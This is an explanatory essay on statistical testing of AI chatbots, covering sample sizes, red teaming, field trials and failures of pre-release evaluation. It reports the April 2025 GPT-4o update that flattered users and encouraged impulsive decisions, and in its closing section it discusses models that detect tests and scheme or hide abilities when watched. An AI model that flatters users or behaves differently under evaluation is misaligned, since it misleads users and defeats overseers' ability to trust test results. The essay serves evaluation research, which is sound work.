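All of these methods depend on someone or something that can recognise a right answer. The benefits officers can look up a deadline, but experts may be unable to check a long legal analysis or a proposed treatment for a rare disease in a reasonable time. Model graders will usually give a verdict anyway. Without reference labels, a tester can't tell how often those verdicts are right. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that every question about a grader itself requires either reference labels or an experiment that varies the wording of its instructions. The experiment can show that a grader is unstable, but a stable grader may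 still be wrong. Agreement among graders is also weak evidence that they are right as long as they tend to make the same mistakes.

Some researchers test outputs against properties that any correct answer must have. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes optimisation, the search for the best plan under given limits, as a rare field in which metamorphic rules, which govern how an answer can change when the problem changes, are provably valid. For example, giving a delivery company the option of using an extra van can't raise its lowest possible cost. If a model's solution breaks this rule, researchers can tell that the model is wrong without knowing the cheapest plan. They don't yet have comparable rules for most legal or medical advice, where rewording a question can change its meaning.

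Another approach is to divide an answer into parts that people can check, as Softserve did. This works when correct parts guarantee a correct answer, as they do under a fixed medical guideline. But in a legal opinion, every cited rule may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong because the model overlooked an exception. Researchers would need to find out how often checking the parts misses such errors in different kinds of task.

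To study how well people judge outputs outside their expertise, researchers could use problems whose answers they know but the judges don't. For example, benefits officers could assess advice on tax law, with or without a model's help, while tax lawyers establish which answers are wrong. Researchers could then measure how many errors the officers catch, and whether the help makes them more accurate or only more confident. The errors should come from real model outputs where possible, because errors that researchers insert may be easier to spot.

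## How many tests are enough

Suppose the town requires its chatbot to answer at least 90% of questions correctly, and its officers find 94 correct answers in a random sample of 100. The chatbot may meet the requirement, or it may fall short and have scored well by chance. The town can calculate how likely a chatbot that falls short would be to score this well, and use that to decide how many questions to test.

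### Testing a score against a threshold

Schweighofer and colleagues start by assuming that the system is not good enough, meaning its true accuracy is 90% or less. The tester then calculates the p-value, the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would score at least as well as this one did. If the p-value is below a limit the tester chose beforehand, usually 5%, the tester rejects the assumption and passes the system.

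On 100 questions, a system with a true accuracy of 90% makes ten mistakes on average. The probability that it makes six or fewer is

P(X ≤ 6) = Σ C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.117, summed over k = 0 to 6

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are wrong. As in the classifier example given earlier, a score of 94% is therefore not enough on 100 questions but is enough on 200, where the p-value falls to 0.032. The confidence intervals lead to the same decisions. The lowest true accuracy compatible with the result is 88.5% for 100 questions and 90.4% for 200.

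The tester can also work out in advance that the pass mark is 96 out of 100, or 188 out of 200. If a chatbot scores lower, the town doesn't have enough evidence to rely on it, but missing the pass mark doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is bad. A score of 94 out of 100 is still better evidence for an accuracy above 90% than below it.

The 5% limit controls false passes, but a test can also fail a system that is good enough. Statisticians call the probability that a good system passes the power of the test. With 200 questions and a pass mark of 188, it depends heavily on how far the system exceeds the requirement:

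| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 94% | 58% |
| 96% | 94% |

A chatbot with a true accuracy of 94% would need a little over 400 questions for a 90% chance of passing. At 92% it would need about 1,800, because halving the margin above the threshold roughly quadruples the number of questions.

The town wants separate results for German and for other languages. If it requires 90% in each group and tests 200 questions per group, a chatbot that is 94% accurate in both has a 0.58 chance of passing in each group and about a one in three chance of passing in both (0.58 × 0.58). The town can improve those odds by writing more questions or finding a better chatbot. It could also lower the threshold, but it should do so only before it sees the results and only if the chatbot's use is low-risk enough.

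### Repeated questions are not new evidence

The calculation assumes that every case is an independent draw from the application domain. Testers of generative models often break this assumption by asking each question several times to see how much the answers vary. If the town asks 200 questions five times each, it gets 1,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

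Let σ² be the variance of a single answer's score, m the number of times the town asks each question, and ρ the correlation between two answers to the same question. The variance of the average score for one question has m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the m answers to a question were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. A correlation of ρ between the answers multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ and divides the effective number of independent answers by the same factor. With five answers per question and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 1,000 / 3.4 = 294 independent ones.

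Treating repeated answers as independent can change whether the chatbot passes. If 920 of the 1,000 answers are correct, a tester who does this gets a p-value of about 0.02 against the 90% requirement and passes the chatbot. With 294 effective answers, the p-value is about 0.13 and the chatbot doesn't pass. More repeats would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of answers to these 200 questions is equivalent to only 200 / 0.6 = 333 independent ones. The town would learn far more by asking 1,000 different questions once each, but its officers would have to write many more reference answers.

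Answers may also be related because several questions come from the same resident or concern the same official letter. Testers can account for this by grouping related answers, drawing whole groups at random with replacement, and computing the score each time. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of scores from which they can take a confidence interval.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this method for a benchmark of 544 easy questions. They asked each model every question six times, for 3,264 answers per model. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of them right, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. If the researchers had treated the answers as independent, the margin would have been about 0.5 points, which is much too narrow. Outsiders can check such a calculation only if they have the result for each question, which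 benchmark makers rarely share, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*.

### Right once and right every time

Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent a model is, which was the main purpose of Humanity's First Exam. Its questions are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Humanity's First Exam groups the questions into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill.

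A model gets full credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly in four tries, which makes 16 correct answers in all. The researchers had six tries per question, so they calculated the share of all possible sets of four tries in which every answer was right. A model that was right five times out of six gets C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third, for that question. The family's score is the product of the four results.

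The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. If every answer were independent, the stricter score would be the single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16, as shown in the last column below.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
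| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Small differences in single-try accuracy become large ones when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure. Some of the gap comes from refusals, which the researchers counted as failures. Without the refusals, Opus would have scored 67.4%.

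All the models did better than they would have with independent errors, because their errors clustered on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A developer may be able to fix the consistent errors by finding their cause. For the occasional errors, asking again may help if someone can tell which answer is right.

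The figure a tester needs depends on how the model will be used. Single-try accuracy matters to a resident who asks the town's chatbot one question, but an agent that has to read 16 forms correctly to complete a task must be right every time.

The variants were also more informative than repeats usually are. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between questions in the same family was 0.09 to 0.20. At 0.20, four variants give as much information as 2.5 independent questions (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.20)), whereas four repeats with a correlation of 0.6 give as much as 1.4. So a tester with a limited budget should probably vary the questions before repeating them. Even a change that looks harmless can matter a lot. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

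None of these scores shows how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved errors in visual perception, which would not affect a text-only chatbot. Most of the 18 models, however, came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their own mistakes did not affect which questions were kept. The comparison with people is also incomplete. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they had one try each and didn't see the variants, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been.

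### Many requirements at once

A test catalogue rarely has only one requirement. If a tester checks twenty, each with a 5% risk of a false pass, and the system meets none of them, the chance of at least one false pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

provided the tests are independent. A supplier could then advertise the one requirement its system had "passed". Schweighofer and colleagues therefore want testers to limit the risk of any false pass across the whole set. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the twenty then has a limit of 0.25%, and the overall risk is just under 5%. With many tests, this correction can be stricter than necessary, and statisticians have developed others that fail fewer good systems.

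The problem is different when a certificate requires a pass on all twenty. A system that misses one requirement can get the certificate only through a false pass on that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time even without a correction. But good systems now have a much harder time. If each test has 90% power, a system that is good enough in every respect passes all twenty with a probability of only

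0.9²⁰ = 0.12

Each test needs about 99.5% power for such a system to have a 90% chance of earning the certificate. If the system is 94% accurate and the requirement is 90%, this raises the number of cases per test from a little over 400 to roughly 760. Adding the Bonferroni correction raises it to about 1,300. The correction is worth the extra cases if buyers may rely on individual passes, but it is unnecessary if the regime publishes only an all-or-nothing certificate.

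These figures also depend on the tests being independent. If the tester uses the same answers to check several requirements, the results will often be correlated, and a good system's chance of passing all of them will usually be higher than 12%. Catalogue authors can raise that chance further by merging requirements that measure nearly the same thing.

Retakes cause the same problem as multiple requirements. If a system has a 5% chance of falsely passing a test on each attempt, it has a 51% chance of falsely passing at least once in 14 attempts, even with new questions every time. A test report should therefore list every attempt.

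### The rule of three

A 90% requirement is far too low for some failures, such as the chatbot telling someone who is about to be evicted that they can safely ignore a court letter. The town would want this to happen almost never, and a good test will probably find no failures. But a test could also find none because it was too small.

If the failure rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher at the usual 5% limit, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05:

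(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. It also works in reverse, so 200 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at this rate, with a billion requests |
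|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be acceptable for an application that answers 20,000 questions a year for a town, since it would fail once every five years on average. At the same rate, a general assistant that handles a billion requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were clumsy sentences, but even one failure that gives someone usable instructions for a weapon may be unacceptable.

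A tester who sees one failure can still rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but needs about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000. The tester has to plan for this before starting, because someone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

Running 300,000 trials on a language model is feasible, but a person or a program has to judge the answers. Suppose a model grader catches 70% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Because the grader misses some failures, the tester needs about 430,000 trials without a confirmed failure. The grader would also raise more than 21,000 false alarms, which would take one officer about a year to check at five minutes each.

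### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced this limit long before generative models existed. Two 1993 papers examined software for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. Regulators and manufacturers wanted failure probabilities as low as one in a billion per flight or per hour, and both papers concluded that testing could not demonstrate probabilities that low.

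In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see a failure.

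They also looked at ways to shorten the test. Developers normally fix each fault they find, so one could plot how the failure rate falls with each repair and extend the curve. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability. The last of these would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

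Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions' failures are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, and each version failed on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Testing can reveal a strong dependence like this but can't rule out a weak one, and even a weak one would make the calculated failure rate far too low. For the same reason, a developer can't claim extreme reliability for a chatbot by having three models check its answers and multiplying their error rates.

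Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident someone should be after seeing a system work perfectly. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they calculated the probability that a system that has worked for a time t₀ will work for a further time t:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. For a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without a failure. The same calculation applies approximately to independent answers. After 10,000 answers without a dangerous one, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of dangerous ones is 10,000 / 11,000, or 91%.

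Someone who has good reasons to trust a system before testing it can be more confident in it, so Littlewood and Strigini examined what those reasons might be. One is a good development process, but there is usually little evidence that the process works. If all ten products made with a method were sufficiently reliable, an observer who knew nothing else about the method should estimate the probability that the next one will be too at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. Another reason is a mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its environment, which may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any of them alone, but in their view not nearly enough to support a failure rate of one in a billion.

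In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the main argument of their 1993 paper but objected to readers who took it to set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. What a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also observed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the test environment is realistic and whether the oracle recognises wrong answers.

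This describes generative models well. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. A chatbot is not tied to a physical process such as a flight, and a company can run thousands of copies at once to collect millions of trials. But the company needs realistic questions and a trustworthy way to judge the answers. Even a failure rate of one in a million still leaves a large service with many failures a day.

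Designers can avoid the problem by not making safety depend on an extremely reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines under which the nuclear industry could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate mechanisms. Bishop (2013), in *Does software have to be ultra reliable in safety critical systems?*, likewise argued that developers can justify stronger safety claims by counting protection outside the software.

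The town could send everyone who mentions an eviction to a member of staff. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of these cases, and the staff member fails to correct it in 5% of those, harm follows in 0.05% of cases. The town could test both figures with a few hundred trials each. But it has to measure the 5% on cases where the chatbot was wrong, because staff may find those cases confusing too.

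### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two questions may both get safe answers, even though the model would answer one dangerously once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures that have not yet occurred.

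The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory allows only three forms for the far end of a distribution. The researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel form, in which −ln q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, where q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

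Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability q of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The values of −ln q are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln q for the worst query by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 queries, give 6.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 3.9, so q is about 2%. The tester would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries, compared with once in 1,000 for the worst query in the test.

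The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

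A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, but an estimate that rough can still help distinguish a model that will probably never show a behaviour from one that will show it within a week. The method can also reveal a risk spread over many queries. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

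Most of the experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Researchers can calculate this directly if they have access to the model's internal probabilities, but testers without that access have to sample many answers to each query. In a smaller experiment that used sampling, researchers collected at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would elicit harmful content more than half the time.

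The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. The trend has to continue beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Because the method uses only ten values, it is sensitive to which queries are sampled. It can also miss failures that have no near misses. If a chatbot goes wrong only when a message contains one particular form number, its elicitation probability may be practically zero for every other message, so there is no trend to extend. The queries after release must also come from the same mix as those in the test, and attackers especially have reason to send different ones.

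### What red teaming can show

A red team searches for rare failures, which is far more efficient than waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. If a failure affects one message in a million, a tester would need about three million random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it, but an expert who suspects the weakness may find it in an afternoon.

A red team's findings don't give a failure rate for ordinary users, even if the team records every attempt. If 50 of 5,000 attacks succeed, the 1% success rate describes only the attacks the team chose, and a determined attacker may concentrate on the 50 that work.

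A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of anything the town cares about. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can miss a behaviour by covering the wrong kind of input or by settling on the best attack found so far. The searches can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice. A report of a search that found nothing should therefore include who searched, for how long, with what access and by which methods. Readers can then judge how hard the team tried, but they still can't tell how many failures remain.

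Two teams that test separately can provide an estimate of how many faults remain. If one finds 40 faults and the other 30, with 12 in common, the first team has found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all faults, there would be 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total. The teams have found 58 between them, so 42 would remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. But the calculation assumes that a fault found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both teams will probably find the easy faults and miss the hard ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so more than 42 faults would probably remain, which is a reason to keep looking.

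Forecasting can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between a cheap model that writes many attacks and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. Forecasts from small trials picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When one model was more than 100 times better, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

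A tester can use both approaches if they keep the results separate. The town could draw several hundred questions at random for its accuracy figure, and have a red team spend a week trying to get dangerous advice from the model. It should fix the problems the team finds and add the prompts that exposed them to the tests it runs after every update, but not to the random sample, because they would make the accuracy figure impossible to interpret.

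### What the formulas still lack

The calculations for thresholds, repeats and clean runs are old and reliable, and a tester can do them in a spreadsheet. But they depend on values that are harder to estimate for open-ended inputs. The correlation ρ is easy to estimate for repeats of the same question, but the town doesn't know which of its different questions the chatbot treats as nearly the same. If fifty differently worded questions all depend on one rule that the chatbot gets wrong, they are closer to one case than to fifty. Researchers could study many models' errors to learn which features of a question make failures occur together, and then tell testers how to group their cases.

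Researchers also have no accepted way to combine a random sample, a forecast and a red team's findings into one estimate. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that people who argued for a system's safety usually combined such evidence informally and often unconvincingly. A company with records of real use could help by giving researchers a small random part of a year's conversations, having them forecast how often each kind of failure occurred in the rest, and comparing the forecasts with what reviewers find there. Since the company already has the conversations, the study could cover more than the thousandfold increase that Jones and colleagues tested, and it would use real users' messages instead of queries written by a model.

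## Checking whether test results predict behaviour in use

A chatbot can pass a well-designed test and still be of little use to residents, or harm them in ways that the test didn't detect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation gap between how AI systems perform in tests before release and in the real world. It cites a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

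Test results can differ from behaviour in use for several reasons. The tasks in a test may be unlike the work the system will do. People may use the system differently from the testers, for instance by leaving out facts that a test question would include. Some problems develop only over long conversations. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### People using chatbots for medical decisions

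Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same models with and without human users. They gave each of 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on an evening out. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

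The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| Model | Chose the right action, alone | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named a relevant condition, in conversation with a participant |
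|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

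Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described the case only partly, though in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average and so had fewer chances to include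 a relevant one.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

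Simulated patients were hardly better at predicting how real users would do. The researchers had a language model play the participant in 300 conversations. These simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, in both cases more often than real users did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did. For GPT-4o, when simulated users did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users did about 10 points better, with a margin of error of 7.5 points. The researchers found no relationship between simulated and real users' success at naming conditions. Testers who use simulated users to cover long conversations should therefore compare them with real ones first.

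The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. A newer model might ask better questions and give clearer advice, but we can't tell from the study how much that would help users. The participants were paid volunteers who imagined their symptoms, and someone who is ill and frightened may behave differently. These limits affect the size of the gap more than the method, which still works on any new model.

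The town can copy the design on a small scale. So far, its officers have marked the chatbot's answers to questions that residents typed themselves. This accounts for residents leaving out facts, but doesn't show what they do with the answers. The town could give 200 residents an invented case each, have half use the chatbot and half the existing website, and ask everyone which form to submit, with which documents and by when.

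### Experienced programmers with and without AI

Test results can also be a poor guide to how useful a system is to professionals. Early experiments found that AI tools made programmers much faster, but the one that reported a 56% speedup only asked them to write a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied real work instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

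The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, taking two hours on average. For each task, they first forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, and measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The developers had forecast an S of −24%, economists had forecast −39%, and machine learning experts had forecast −38%. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so a task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Even after the study, the developers estimated that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

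The trial covered 16 people using early-2025 tools, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues stressed that it did not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't speed up the same developers. The gap between the developers' impressions and the measured times may be the more lasting finding, because many organisations judge AI tools by asking employees whether they save time.

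METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, and probably by more than the trial measured, because the trial no longer worked properly.

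The problem was that developers had come to depend on the tools. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

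Withholding a single task from a trial can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 10% less with it, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 with it, a saving of 52%. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving will be only 10%.

Developers also ran several AI agents at once, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each developer to use AI either for all tasks or for none. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part. A field trial of this kind is therefore easiest to run before people are used to a system.

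### What 28 deployment cases can show

Two trials can't show whether such gaps are common. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which a system did well on a standard measure but fell short in some other way. In one case, about 40% of the programs written by the coding assistant Copilot had security flaws, which a test of whether the code runs would not detect. In another, a legal research tool invented or misstated material in a third of its answers despite its vendor's assurances.

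Mondal and Bhardwaj sort most of the failures into three groups. In the first, the test measures a substitute for the quality of interest, such as fluency instead of correctness. In the second, it measures short-term success, such as whether a student finishes an exercise with AI, but not whether the student can do it alone a month later. In the third, a good average hides poor results for one group of people. The town has already had this third problem with its German and non-German questions.

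The cases are less useful for estimating how often tests mislead. The paper doesn't explain how the cases were found or which were left out, and it presents every case as a failure, so there are no successes to compare them with. Nearly half of the systems are not generative models. These include a formula for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, a hospital model for detecting blood poisoning, and heart monitors in intensive care. Some entries aren't documented failures. One is an inference from research on human memory that AI-written summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

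The authors call the gap "systematic", but this evidence can't establish that. To find out how common the gap is, researchers would have to take a random sample from a list of systems that organisations had tested and put into use, then follow up every system in the sample, including those that worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-documented failures of pre-release testing involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. As well as flattering users, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

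OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the tests that its updates went through:

- Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Experts on the company's staff talked with the model at length to see whether anything seemed wrong.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and with questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
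- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

For its most advanced models, and for products that bring new risks, OpenAI also used red teams and checked for dangerous abilities.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. The experts were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and none of the tests that could have stopped the release measured it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of its release process.

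The A/B test used real users and real conversations, but it missed the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like a model that agrees with them. A more realistic test would not have helped without a better measure of what was good for users. Training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

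Another problem was that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company conceded this in its first account, in a passage quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum. A single flattering reply may do little harm, but a model generates each reply from the conversation so far. Once it has endorsed a user's suspicion about a colleague, that endorsement becomes part of the input for its next reply. A thumbs-up after one reply can't show where the conversation will lead. OpenAI's account doesn't include a controlled comparison of short and long conversations, so it is unclear how much of the harm depended on length.

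By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI to change the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test should catch the same fault next time, but the volunteers and experts are more likely to notice a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

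### Models that recognise tests

All the tests described so far rely on a model responding to a test question as it would to the same question from a user. This may not happen if the model has test awareness, meaning that it recognises it is probably being tested. Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because the problem comes from the test setting, not the choice of questions.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, express the problem as

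ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is how often a model shows some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and P_D is how often it does so in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, and the safety limit is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use, ED is −20 points and the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The model passes the test and exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

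More testing of the same kind can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't either, even if some of the test cases resemble ordinary use. For example, one model might misbehave in every ordinary case and no test-like case, while another misbehaves in half the cases of each kind. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, both models would misbehave 50% of the time. To tell them apart, the tester has to report the results for each kind separately.

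If a model demonstrates an ability in a test, that is still evidence of the ability, whatever the model believed about the setting. Estimates of how often a model does something are less reliable. The least reliable conclusion is that a model rarely deceives people or hides its abilities, because a model that does either has a reason to stop when someone is watching.

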